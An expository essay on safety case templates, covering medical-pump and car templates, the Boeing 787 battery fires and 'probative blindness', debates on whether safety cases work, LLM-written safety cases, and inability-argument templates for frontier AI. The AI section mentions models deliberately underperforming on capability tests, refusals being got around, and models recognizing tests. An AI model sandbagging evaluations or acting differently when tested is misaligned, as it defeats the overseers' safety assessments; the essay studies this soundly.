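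The McMaster group writes in the chapter that the four top-level claims should not have to change whatever the product, but the fourth had already changed since the 2015 article. The group may have moved the earlier claim, about hardware failure, to a lower level. Still, a manufacturer using the 2015 version would have had no separate claim about whether people would operate the pump as its designers assumed.

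### Templates for cars, and the regulators' response

The McMaster researchers later worked with a Toyota research center on a template for adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. In *Principles for Systematic Development of an Assurance Case Template from ISO 26262*, Chowdhury, Lin and colleagues derived the template from the main safety standard for electronic systems in cars by turning the standard's steps into claims. For example, the standard requires companies to estimate how severe a harm could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how well a driver could control it. In the template, the claim that a hazard has the right risk rating rests on three other claims, one for the correctness of each estimate.

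Other steps became much weaker claims. "Safety plan exists, and is refined if necessary" could be true of a very dangerous car. The group had criticized standards for examining the process instead of the product, and a template made from such a standard can have the same fault. The standard was also a limited source of acceptance criteria, because the method for taking them directly from its text applied to only 5% of the 519 requirements that Chowdhury and colleagues counted.

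The proposal handles omissions more carefully. Where the argument depends on a complete list of hazards, the template adds a claim that the developers did their best to find any others. The developers must support this claim by showing how thorough the search was, what it found and what expertise the searchers had. The FDA asks pump manufacturers for a similar, separate argument for completeness.

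Chowdhury (2021), in *Assurance Case Templates*, extended the method to cybersecurity and used the resulting template to look for vulnerabilities in how cars receive software updates over the air. This is encouraging because the template guided a search for weaknesses before they could cause harm. But Chowdhury had developed the template and knew it far better than a hurried engineer at a car company would. The templates in the appendices are only partial.

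No regulator appears to have adopted a product-specific template as its standard. FDA still recommends a unique safety case for each new device. The car templates help companies comply with ISO 26262 but do not replace it. Wassyng and colleagues suggested a similar compromise, in which a committee would use a template as a guide for writing a more traditional standard. They thought this might be "politically more palatable", though less satisfying technically.

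They also admitted that their templates could not yet adequately handle systems built by combining other systems. That could be a serious limitation for modern infusion pumps, which may depend on a hospital's drug library and other IT systems.

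## The Boeing 787 battery and the study of false assurance

An airliner is built by combining other systems, and Wassyng and colleagues said their templates could not yet handle systems of this kind. Each company in the supply chain relies partly on the analyses of the companies below it. On the Boeing 787, three companies and a regulator relied on one inadequate battery test for their conclusions, and the mistake passed from one to the next without the use of a template.

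On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 at a gate in Boston after the passengers had left. Nine days later, a battery failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 as it climbed over Japan. The pilots made an emergency landing at Takamatsu, and four passengers were slightly injured on the evacuation slides, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, grounded American 787s until Boeing had modified the batteries.

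The two batteries were the same model, each with eight lithium-ion cells. In both, a short circuit inside one cell set off thermal runaway, an uncontrolled rise in temperature and pressure, which spread to other cells. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed it would not spread.

### One nail test and the analyses built on it

Boeing had hired the French company Thales to design the part of the electrical system that included the battery, and Thales had hired the Japanese company GS Yuasa to make the battery. In November 2006, GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a fully charged battery to cause a short circuit. The cell heated up and released smoke, while its neighbors grew warmer but did not vent (release gas or fluid through their safety valves). The three companies concluded that a short circuit in one cell would not spread or start a fire. They later said that GS Yuasa had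 done other nail tests on whole batteries, but they had no records of those tests to show the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), according to its report *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014).

GS Yuasa had tested a preproduction battery at well below its maximum operating temperature of 70°C. It also had not grounded the battery case, which is grounded on the airplane. American and Japanese investigators repeated the test under different conditions.

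| Test | Case grounded? | Temperature at the start | Did the failure spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | Typical of flight, about 10–15°C | No |
| NTSB | Yes | 11–14°C | No |
| NTSB | No | 70°C | Yes, to every cell |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | No | 30°C | No |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | Yes | 30°C | Yes |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | Yes | 70°C | Yes |

Heat and grounding both seem to matter, but testing one battery in each setup is not enough to show how much. The Boston battery failed at a temperature typical of flight, so the NTSB's test of a cool, grounded battery did not reproduce everything that happened on the airplane either.

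The 2006 result led Boeing to propose a certification plan without an internal short-circuit test, and the FAA approved the plan in January 2007, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014). Thales used GS Yuasa's figures in its risk analysis, Boeing used Thales's analysis in its 2009 safety assessment, and the FAA accepted Boeing's assessment. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, describe this as an inverted pyramid because each organization endorsed the earlier findings by using them.

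The endorsements were also less independent than they looked. Boeing and Thales had helped GS Yuasa write the failure analysis that Boeing's own analysis relied on, and some reviewers were Boeing representatives authorized to act for the FAA. If all of them relied on the same nail test, the fourth approval added little assurance beyond the first.

Boeing's safety assessment did not state the assumption that a runaway cell would leave its neighbors unharmed, or explain why that should hold in all operating conditions, so reviewers would have found the assumption hard to see. Yet the draft FAA guidance that Boeing said it was following called for applicants to identify and justify the assumptions and data behind a safety analysis. The NTSB thought that if Boeing had considered that the failure might spread between cells, reviewers would probably have demanded more testing or a safer design.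 Following the standard format more closely might therefore have helped.

There had been warnings too. In the same month as the nail test, a development battery caught fire while charging at another supplier, possibly after a short circuit inside a cell. In July 2009 a cell vented during a laboratory test of the electrical system, which the companies themselves investigated and attributed to an internal short circuit caused by repeated over-discharging and rapid recharging. After each incident, engineers improved the protection against charging faults. But a Boeing representative later cited the 2009 incident as further evidence that failures did not spread from cell to cell, because only one cell had vented. The NTSB rejected this because the test was not designed to find out whether a failure would spread.

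### Once in ten million hours

Boeing predicted that a battery cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries failed before the fleet had flown 52,000 hours, a rate of about one failure per 26,000 hours, or nearly 400 times the predicted rate. Two failures are a small sample, but if the prediction had been right, the chance of at least two that early would have been about 1 in 74,000.

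Rae and Alexander give the prediction as one in ten billion flight hours, which would make the error a thousand times larger. The NTSB's report and the Japan Transport Safety Board's *The response from the FAA to the safety recommendation* (2014) both give the figure as one in ten million.

The figure came from about 14,000 industrial cells that GS Yuasa had made to a similar design. No failures had been reported, so the company could not calculate an average failure rate, only an upper limit. If failures happen at random at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). An analyst chooses a confidence level C and finds the rate at which a clean record would have had a probability of only 1 − C:

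λ = −ln(1 − C) / T

GS Yuasa used a confidence level of 60%, which makes the numerator 0.92. The Japan Transport Safety Board objected that 95% is more usual, which would make the numerator 3.0. But that only raises the predicted rate to about one failure in 3 million hours, still more than 100 times too low. Most of the error must come from treating hours of industrial use as hours of flight, which the formula cannot correct for. The industrial cells had a somewhat different chemistry, and the NTSB found no documented comparison of the stresses on the two kinds of cell.

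Boeing's modified battery depends less on such predictions because it sits in a steel enclosure with a duct that carries gases out of the airplane. When a cell vented on a parked 787 at Narita in January 2014, the failure did not spread to the other cells, and the enclosure kept the leaked fluid out of the cabin.

### Probative blindness

Rae and Alexander call this failure "probative blindness". A safety activity is probatively blind if it gives people "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". The term applies to a particular piece of work, such as the 2006 nail test, and not to nail tests in general. Another team could learn a great deal from the same technique.

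The 787 is one of four cases in the study. The second is Deepwater Horizon, and the third is the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth in 2003 after insulating foam damaged its wing during launch. The fourth is an Australian government program to subsidize home insulation. Four young installers died under the program between October 2009 and February 2010, two of them electrocuted while using metal staples with foil insulation.

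For each case, Rae and Alexander listed the safety activities mentioned in official reports and supporting documents. They excluded activities that had never taken place, had made people aware of the danger without leading them to act, had never been meant to reveal anything about safety, or had no connection with the accident. People had carried out the remaining activities and expected them to be informative, but had come away with their beliefs unchanged.

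People who didn't know about a risk are hard to distinguish from people who knew and didn't act. Some passages in the Columbia investigators' report suggest that NASA managers irresponsibly accepted a known risk. Rae and Alexander found no direct evidence of this and counted the shuttle reviews as blind. They also assumed that people had acted reasonably on their beliefs, which rules out willful negligence from the start.

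A good test of a safe system also leaves everyone as confident as before, so unchanged beliefs are not a fault in themselves. The criterion works in this study because the researchers already knew the systems were dangerous. It would need adjusting for a system that has not failed.

Rae and Alexander found that blindness took four forms:

- **Missing a hazard or misjudging it.** The Australian program's officials and consultants held risk workshops after industry representatives had raised training and electrocution. The risk register they produced left out training and workplace safety altogether.
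- **Blaming the test for a bad result.** The crew of Deepwater Horizon lowered the pressure in the drill pipe to check the cement seal, and the pressure rose again, a sign that the seal was leaking. They explained this as a "bladder effect" and accepted a different test in its place.
- **Judging bad news more strictly than good news.** Shuttle managers required engineers to prove that the foam strike was dangerous, when they should have required proof that it was not.
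- **Losing the uncertainty on the way up.** The engineers who assessed the damage to Columbia were unsure of their findings, but much of their doubt had disappeared by the time the results reached the managers running the mission.

### Seven conditions

Rae and Alexander also suggest seven conditions that lead to probative blindness. The examples come from their four cases.

| Condition | Example |
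|---|---|
| Strong prior belief in safety, as on the Nimrod | GS Yuasa's industrial cells had a clean record |
| A shift of purpose from safety to compliance | A generic decision tree determined how the Deepwater Horizon crew tested the cement |
| Success means finding no problems | NASA analysts calculated that foam loss was very unlikely |
| A strong desire for certainty and closure | Officials reassured the Australian minister with a "comprehensive risk assessment" |
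| Too little skill or information | The engineer who modeled Columbia's damage had used the software only twice before |
| Separation of safety work from design or operations | The insulation program's formal industry consultation included no electrical trades |
| Difficulty in responding to problems | Officials treated the insulation program's start date as non-negotiable |

Safety work shifts to compliance because it is much easier to show that people did a safety activity than that the activity improved safety. Managers then ask whether the work is finished and stop asking what it revealed. At the Australian inquiry, a lawyer asked the responsible minister whether he should have found out how high the remaining risk was. The minister said no, because the next sentence of his briefing described what officials proposed to do about it. The consultants who had run the risk workshops said they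 were not experts in the risks, while the officials said they had hired the consultants as experts.

The decision tree on Deepwater Horizon is the closest of these examples to a template. A team was waiting on the rig to run a cement bond log, another way of checking the cement, but flew back to shore without running it because the decision tree indicated that pressure tests alone would be enough. Experts had decided in advance what evidence a well would need, but Rae and Alexander judged their tree too generic to account for all the conditions at this one. The crew then relied on the pressure test that they misread.

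Rae and Alexander also point out that the word "compliance" appears 58 times in the NTSB's report on the 787 and "risk" only 18 times. This is weak evidence, since investigators can hardly discuss certification without mentioning compliance.

Engineers use most safety activities both to look for danger and to reassure customers, regulators and managers. Rae and Alexander accept that both purposes are normal and necessary. But people can lose sight of the first and define success as finding nothing. They may even draw up schedules that assume no test will find a problem, so an engineer who does find one delays the project.

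Before the flight preceding Columbia's last, for example, NASA analysts put the probability that no foam would come off the relevant area at 99%. They left out several known losses and treated missing records as evidence that no foam had been lost. A later review estimated a 10% chance of losing the foam ramp, ten times the risk NASA's figure implied. During Columbia's final flight, managers also worried more about what the foam strike would do to the safety rationale for later missions than about the danger to the shuttle itself.

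Boeing also had its own requirement that the probability of the battery emitting smoke be below one in 10 million, and the predicted rate of venting was about that figure. People have less reason to question a number when it is the one they need, though the match doesn't show that anyone derived the prediction from the requirement.

GS Yuasa's inspections were similarly reassuring. The company scanned finished cells for defects and rejected fewer than 1%, but the NTSB found that the scans were too coarse to show small debris or wrinkles in the cells' windings. A low rejection rate was therefore likely whether or not the cells had these defects. Investigators never established what caused the short circuits, so it is unclear whether sharper scans would have prevented them.

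### How far four disasters can take the argument

Rae and Alexander chose four cases in which existing accounts treated beliefs about safety as important, so it is not surprising that they found mistaken confidence in all of them. They had no comparison group of projects that ended well, and they took the causal claims in the accident reports at face value. They present the seven conditions as "cautious hypotheses rather than proven conclusions".

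Rae and Alexander also believe that these conditions exist in many, perhaps most, organizations that work with safety-critical systems, so finding that they existed before a disaster is weak evidence that they caused it. They propose studying ordinary safety work to see how often it changes a design or operations. Until somebody does, the four forms of blindness are better supported than the seven conditions, because investigators documented what people did with particular test results.

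### Which conditions a template could worsen

The study does not examine templates, so their effect on each condition must be inferred. Templates are most likely to worsen the shift to compliance, because a manager can see at a glance whether a form is complete. A template with blanks only for supporting material also encourages people to equate success with finding no problems, and a manager who wants closure can easily get it from a completed form.

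A template gives an inexperienced team expert reasoning to follow, but it can also hide the team's inexperience from reviewers. Rae and Alexander warn that attention to format, especially in a complicated notation, can distract authors and reviewers from the content. Templates probably also make it easier for outsiders to write about a system they hardly know, although companies separated safety work from design long before they had templates.

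Templates would have little effect on the other conditions. GS Yuasa's confidence came from thousands of working cells, and no document format would have removed it. Templates can add to prior belief only where earlier approvals have given the format a good reputation. They also can't create the time and money to fix a problem. The Australian officials would have faced the same start date with any risk register.

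A strict template might have stopped the nail test from counting as evidence. After the fires, the NTSB recommended tests that reproduce the battery's installation on the aircraft under the conditions that produce the most severe outcome. GS Yuasa's test would not have met that criterion for either heat or grounding.

But someone would have had to think of the criterion beforehand. The FAA had written nine special conditions for the 787's lithium-ion batteries, one of which required the design to rule out uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure. Boeing and FAA representatives later testified that they had believed only overcharging could cause such an increase. In 2008, an industry committee that included Boeing, Thales, GS Yuasa and the FAA completed a new standard for aircraft lithium batteries, which contained no specific procedure for simulating an internal short circuit.

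## Attempts to test whether safety cases work

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) advised the US presidential commission on Deepwater Horizon when many people were proposing safety cases as the remedy for offshore drilling. She argued against adopting them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She has held up civil aviation's certification system, which the Boeing 787 went through, as an alternative. The dispute that followed her paper is still the best introduction to how little anyone has measured the effects of safety cases.

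### Do industries with safety cases have more accidents?

Leveson summarized her objections in *NYTimes* (2014), an email discussion among safety engineers that took its title from a newspaper article. She thinks that reviewers share the confirmation bias of the people who write safety cases, and that regulators lack the expertise to judge every kind of argument companies might submit. A European regulator told her that the systems in his industry had become too complex for his staff to understand in detail, so they accepted the applicants' probability calculations. When she asked how they could tell whether the calculations were reasonable, he had no answer.

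Staffing makes this worse. By Leveson's figures, Norway had about 100 people overseeing 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500, or roughly one for every 58 installations.

Her claim that accident rates are higher in some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, drew the most attention. Peter Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that published North Sea data did not support the claim. He had an interest in the answer, having helped to develop Britain's offshore safety case system and been the principal architect of Australia's offshore regulator. His data begin in the late 1990s, several years after Britain introduced offshore safety cases, so they cannot show how accident rates changed when it did.

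Changes between single years prove even less about whether safety cases work. The campaigning magazine Hazards reported official figures from 2010 showing that North Sea hydrocarbon releases had risen from 61 to 85. The increase is worrying, but British operators had safety cases in both years.

In 2014 Leveson called it "dicey at best" to link countries' accident rates to how they regulate safety. She pointed out that Britain's good record on workplace safety began at least a century before safety cases. Comparisons between industries have the same weakness. Leveson cited civil aviation and SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, as very safe without safety cases. Wilkinson objected that one navy with a few classes of submarine can write detailed rules for all of them, whereas offshore platforms differ in design and belong to many companies.

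Wilkinson also thought Leveson gave too much weight to the Nimrod accident. Leveson stated in the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* that the accident report had cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the loss. But the report, by Haddon-Cave, blamed a bad safety case rather than the use of safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that Leveson's criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's, but the two are not independent findings because she drew on his report.

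Wilkinson and Leveson disagree less about confirmation bias than they seem to. Wilkinson accepts that it is a problem and relies on a well-paid, expert regulator to challenge each safety case. Leveson argues that the United States would not pay for one. She makes a good argument that safety cases would work badly under a weak regulator, but Wilkinson shows that her claim that they cause accidents lacked support. He does not show that they prevent accidents. The study he most wanted her to quote, a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, covered *perceived* benefits. It found good support for the view that safety cases improve hazard identification, and mixed views on whether they improve safety culture.

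Ladkin, another participant in the email discussions, thought the problem was misnamed. His *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014) described people accepting a safety case because it is long and because honest people worked hard on it. In another message, he reported seeing no systematic bias among assessors who work with safety cases. He knew companies that submitted the same case for the same equipment to both aviation certifiers and safety case regulators. If that is common, comparing the two systems will reveal little about the documents.

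Leveson prefers prescriptive rules. She wrote that when a company must follow a specific process, the work is not subject to confirmation bias, because nobody chooses which information to submit. The 787 is a counterexample, because Boeing's representative treated a cell failure as reassuring within a regulated certification process. But a strict template is closer to such rules than to an argument each company makes up for itself. It would also ease her worry about regulators' expertise.

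In the 1970s, a British government committee found that prescribing safety measures encouraged compliance without thought, as Graydon and Holloway (2016) recount in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Britain turned to safety cases to prevent this, and critics now fear that templates encourage the same habit.

### What a proper comparison would involve

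Nine years after Leveson's paper, Habli and colleagues still considered the evidence for the value of safety cases weak. The main work they found was a 2017 review for NASA, in which Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed the literature and conducted interviews. The review lists seven claims that supporters make, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and make certification more efficient. But the interviewees were reporting on their own practice, and the literature contained very little systematic testing.

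In 2020 Graydon, a NASA researcher, turned such claims into testable hypotheses. Each hypothesis is that a certain form of argument gives a certain person more of some benefit than an alternative does. It would be easy to write one about templates, for instance that regulators approve fewer dangerous pumps when manufacturers use a template. Habli and colleagues thought hypotheses of this kind left out too much, because the result probably depends on the system and the organization.

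They sketched an example study of aircraft software that would compare a GSN safety case, a detailed hazard log and the usual certification documents by counting the safety events caused by software over five years of operation. They guessed that a clearer argument would make little difference for conventional wheel brakes but would help with software that taxis an aircraft by itself. If they are right, templates are limited because they are easiest to write for familiar systems, where a clear argument helps least.

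Such a study would be expensive, and Habli and colleagues were unsure that industry would pay for it. They also rejected the idea that a safety case might have no effect, because it always costs money that a company could have spent on other safety work.

### Putting numbers on confidence

A reliable way to calculate how much confidence to place in an argument would make safety cases much easier to compare. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed methods. Five used Bayesian networks, which calculate the probability of a claim from the probabilities of the things it depends on. Six used related theories that treat uncertainty separately from disbelief, and one used weighted averages.

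They tried to find a case in which each method gave an implausible answer, and succeeded for nine. Two of the other three came without a worked example they could reproduce, and the third had an example that they could not adapt. One common fault was that a method hid missing or unfavorable evidence. An average shows how this can happen:

confidence = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

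Here c is the confidence that each hazard is under control, and w is the weight the analyst gives it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system has 20 equally weighted hazards. The evidence is perfect for 19 of them (c = 1) and absent for the last (c = 0). The result is 95%, even if the last hazard is a fire that would destroy the aircraft. If the analyst divides one well-controlled hazard into five smaller ones, the result rises to 96%, although nothing about the aircraft has changed. Graydon and Holloway found that the results of some of the methods also depend on how analysts divide up hazards.

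Only two of the 12 methods had any empirical support. For one, Cyra and Górski had 31 master's students judge short arguments on a five-point scale. The method's answers typically differed from a student's by 0.66 to 1.10 points, about as much as students' own answers differed when they repeated a judgment. But the researchers used the same data to set up and test the method, and students may judge arguments badly. For the other, Nair and colleagues gave a presentation to 21 safety experts and asked whether the method would make assessments more accurate. Thirteen agreed and eight were neutral, but opinions given after a presentation are weak evidence of accuracy.

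Researchers are still working on the problem. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) propose a new method that they call simple, systematic and sound. In *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2026) point out that the usual tree diagram does not show when a single factor undermines several branches. The 787's nail test was such a factor, and a template drawn as a tree could hide a similar one in every safety case built from it.

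### What practitioners and reviewers do

Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, interviewed nine of the 45 people they invited, including two assessors from a US certifying agency. The participants rated the importance of each benefit of assurance cases on a five-point scale. Better communication and more rigorous thinking about safety scored highest, at 3.86 each. A safety analyst said that writing an argument down makes you notice your assumptions and ask whether you have evidence for them.

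Some participants worried that safety cases were so flexible that a manufacturer could leave out an aspect of safety through bias or self-interest. One analyst reported benefiting a lot from safety case patterns. These are the views of a few people willing to talk about safety cases, recruited partly through personal contacts, and nobody checked whether their systems were safer.

Hobbs approached confirmation bias more directly, with an experiment on whether the notation people use affects how they structure an argument. The software company BlackBerry QNX says there is "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias, and has traditionally prepared two arguments to make up for the notation's limited ways of expressing doubt. Both concerns are about how people write arguments, and an argument that is structured differently does not necessarily miss more dangers.

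*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, provides the most revealing figures on reviewers, although the study was designed to collect examples of bad reasoning, not to measure reviewers. Two of the researchers separately read parts of three real safety cases, marked the flaws and then agreed on a final list.

| Safety case | Flaws marked by reviewer A | Flaws marked by reviewer B | Flaws on the final list |
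|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Managing European airspace as a whole | 10 | 8 | 14 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3 | 0 | 2 |

In the first safety case, the reviewers could have found at most four of the same flaws (15 + 18 − 29). All four were of one type, using evidence that did not support the claim. For example, the authors claimed that the design of flight crew training was valid, but three of their four supporting statements said only that parts of the training had been specified. The reviewers found 13 flaws of other types, none of them in common.

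Fifteen of the 16 flaws of that type came from the same piece of reasoning, which the authors used repeatedly. Reviewer B marked it every time. Reviewer A marked the first few instances and chose to ignore the rest. That may have been a sensible way to save time, but it could also lead a reviewer to overlook a fault that recurs in every copy of a template. The study had only two reviewers, neither an expert in the systems, so it cannot show how common this is. It does suggest that approval by one careful reader is weak evidence that an argument is sound.

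Nobody had planted the flaws, so there was no way to know how many both reviewers missed. No published experiment appears to have planted known flaws in safety cases and compared reviewers with and without a template. The experiments on patterns are about writing cases. *An Experiment on Dependability Case Development based on Argumentation Patterns* (2013) describes one in Japan, and Yamamoto (2014), in *An Evaluation of Argument Patterns Based on Data Flow*, applied patterns to a smart card system. Patterns could make cases easier to write without helping anyone notice a danger.

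*Continuously revised assurance cases with stakeholders' cross-validation* describes the Aspen project, in which developers, operators and users argued for and against the dependability of a system in GSN. Competing parties were meant to check each other's claims because they would suffer if those claims were false. Service failures still occurred, and without a similar project for comparison, we can't tell whether the arguments prevented other failures.

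Experiments have tested software inspection more thoroughly than safety cases. In one experiment with both students and professionals, reviewers with a checklist found no more faults than reviewers without a set method, while reviewers who followed specific scenarios found more. If safety cases are similar, a template's value to a reviewer will depend on what it makes the reviewer do.

None of this research separates the effect of a template from the effect of the safety case itself. To do that, researchers would have to give two groups of reviewers the same systems and evidence, with the same hidden flaws, presented to one group in a standard template and to the other in a structure the author devised. Suppose reviewers miss 40% of the flawed cases in one format and 60% in the other. By the usual statistical formula, researchers would need about 95 independent reviews of flawed cases in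 each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a difference. They would also need to include flawless cases, to check that the group that caught more flaws was not simply rejecting everything.

### Safety cases written by language models

A language model can fill in a template without anyone doing the thinking the template was meant to prompt. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) of NASA looked for evidence that such models help. They found 14 publications, eight of which tried to measure how well a model did. They judged that none showed the model worked.

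Four publications tested models on safety case notation, but the answers are in online manuals. Six tested whether a model could reproduce what people had written. In one, researchers gave a model 58 propositions from an argument about the Large Hadron Collider and asked for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine them. The model's answers fully matched more than half of the defeaters people had written. But the human examples were older than the models and may have been in their training data. They also came from small academic exercises, which leave out much of what a real safety case needs.

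Graydon and Lehman give an example of a fluent answer that missed the subject. A Google search about safety cases for PES, probably meaning programmable electronic systems, produced an AI overview. The overview correctly listed claim, argument and evidence as parts of a safety case, but it was about personal protective equipment and recommended masks and gloves.

Early models also had trouble with the format. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) found that models often produced unstructured lists when their instructions contained no specialist knowledge, and that GPT-4 Turbo invented a GSN element called "Argument". Current models probably make few such mistakes. This is only partly an improvement, because a reviewer can spot a malformed diagram much more easily than a missing hazard.

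*Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) compared cases written by GPT-4o with human-written ones from two collections. It reports that the model recovered 75% of the human elements in one collection and 99% in the other, but scored only 0.50 and 0.18 out of 1, respectively, for linking them correctly. The paper concludes that GPT-4o captures content better than structure.

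The first half of that conclusion is doubtful. The researchers' method pairs each human-written element with the most suitable machine-written one and sets no minimum similarity. A long enough case could therefore score well whatever it contained. The average similarity of the text was only about 0.04 to 0.11 out of 1. The low scores for links are also hard to interpret, because the original cases contained only text and the researchers had GPT-4o add the links in a separate step.

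They also trained a classifier to tell human-written cases from machine-written ones, and it scored about 0.94 out of 1. The collection had 217 machine-written cases in GSN but only seven human-written ones, so the classifier may have learned the habits of a few people. Knowing who wrote an argument also doesn't show whether it is sound, and the researchers present the tool as a way to choose which cases people should inspect more closely.

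Other researchers want models to review safety cases. The method in *LLMs as Judges* (2025) turns review criteria into formal rules and then into instructions for a model. This could help with documents of several hundred pages, for example by finding claims that have no evidence. Hazards that nobody listed are harder to find. If the same model writes and reviews a safety case, it will probably overlook the same hazards both times.

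Using a language model to fill in a template also removes clues that have helped outsiders notice careless work. A model would probably have replaced the walruses in the oil companies' Gulf plans with manatees, which do live there, and named a living expert to call, so the plans would have looked carefully written. Unfinished entries, like the Nimrod's open hazards, may also disappear, because a model can write a plausible paragraph for each one.

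Filling in a template used to be a weak safeguard, because an engineer who spent weeks on it might notice something wrong. Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may work partly by making engineers understand their systems better, which automation could prevent. Graydon and Lehman also argue that the thinking is the hard part. Supervising a model is a different job from writing the argument, and nobody knows how well people supervise. Graydon and Lehman propose giving human engineers argument patterns and checklists of the doubts that commonly defeat those arguments, a cheaper alternative that researchers could test against the models.

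## Safety case templates for frontier AI

Templates for AI safety cases appeared before there was an agreed way to write one. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketched what a safety case for a current model might look like, but cautioned that they did not claim it would be sufficient or sound. A month later, in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) published a much fuller template for one danger, cyberattacks. This second group worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, and at the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute.

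The sketch and the template both use an inability argument, which holds that an AI system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a given harm, even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues chose it as the simplest and best understood argument available. Developers were already relying on it, often without spelling it out, when they tested a model for dangerous skills, saw low scores and concluded that they could release it. The template sets out the steps between the scores and the conclusion. Goemans and colleagues drew on earlier templates for self-driving vehicles and called their own a proof of concept.

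In January 2026 Lee and colleagues proposed a set of reusable parts rather than a single template. They reviewed 112 studies and sorted the claims, arguments and evidence into types that an author can combine. They argue that models change too quickly for experts to write every safety case from scratch, and that teams with no experience of safety cases will often have to write them. Their patterns deal with recurring problems, such as a system whose dangers become known only through testing. They distinguish a pattern from a "fixed template", but the difference is small in practice, because they also expect authors to build whole safety cases from reusable modules, replacing only the specific claim and the evidence.

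One of these modules has a flaw that matters for inability arguments. Its example claim is that a system is not capable of causing serious harm, and the support offered is that training makes the system refuse forbidden requests. But a model that refuses may still be capable of causing harm if someone gets around the refusal. Anthropic avoided this confusion when it tested Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. It used a "helpful-only" version, without the usual training to refuse, and reported that even this version was well below the capability needed to run an online influence operation by itself.

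### One inability argument, step by step

The steps below follow Goemans and colleagues in outline, but they would be much the same for a biological weapon or another severe harm.

The template's first step is to specify the harm by naming an attacker, a method and a target, for example a person without technical skills who uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in a country's critical infrastructure. The author need only cover the easiest attacks, on the assumption that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumption may hold better for people than for AI models, which can fail at an easy task and manage a hard one. An author in a hurry could copy the template's own examples, which Goemans and colleagues said were not exhaustive. An author who found evidence of an easier route to the same harm would have to answer differently, but such evidence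 may be hard to find. Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so a search of published work can find nothing even when an easier route exists.

The next step is to state the capability that the harm requires. In the cyber template, the model would have to raise the unskilled attacker to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". An author can easily set the level too high, such as "expert-level hacking", which sounds cautious but lets more models pass. A single case of someone causing the harm without the stated capability should be enough to make the author revise the requirement.

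Nobody can safely test a model on a real power grid, so the third step is to choose tasks that stand in for it. Goemans and colleagues suggest "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. A computer can score these. They admit that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly on, and their remedy is to give the same tasks to people. If apprentices fail them too, the model's failure is not evidence that it is below apprentice level. However, the template also accepts experts' estimates of how people would do, which are cheaper and much less likely to produce an unexpected result.

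A low score means little unless the evaluators tried hard to get a high one. They can reword the instructions, give the model a web browser and other tools, let it work through many steps, and fine-tune it (train it further on examples of the task). Goemans and colleagues say evaluators should continue until further effort brings little improvement. An author can write that the team followed best practice and stopped at that point, and a reader will find this hard to dispute. A higher score from another team, using its own tools on the same model, would settle the matter. That would still leave a doubt, which Goemans and colleagues include in the template, that a government's hackers may have better training examples than any evaluator.

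The last blank is the result, for example that the model did not score above the apprentice baseline. It is the only entry an author cannot honestly fill in without running a test, and if the threshold was fixed beforehand, the model can fail. Models do fail such tests. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With suitable tools, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out attacks that use them, without step-by-step human direction. No one can make a cyber inability argument for this model, so OpenAI relied on safeguards instead. An inability claim can also fail for one harm and hold for another. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had treated three models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but below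 that level in AI self-improvement.

The author also has to claim that nothing is missing. Goemans and colleagues leave three of these claims as assumptions without evidence. One is harmless, since every cyberattack is either a known type or a new one. The other two are that only the choice of tasks and thresholds matters in the tests, and that a score can be too low for only two reasons, poor effort by the evaluators and deliberate underperformance by the model. Labelling these as assumptions is honest, but an author who inherits them has no particular reason to examine them.

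Small doubts about each step of a safety case can add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of the cyber template with seven components, all of which had to be true, and calculated that an author must be 99.3% sure of each to be 95% sure of the conclusion, if the components are independent (0.993⁷ is about 0.95). If the author is only 90% sure of each, confidence in the conclusion falls to 48%. The researchers doubted that anyone could reach 99.3% on matters such as whether executives would withdraw a profitable model in an emergency.

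### When the model recognizes the test

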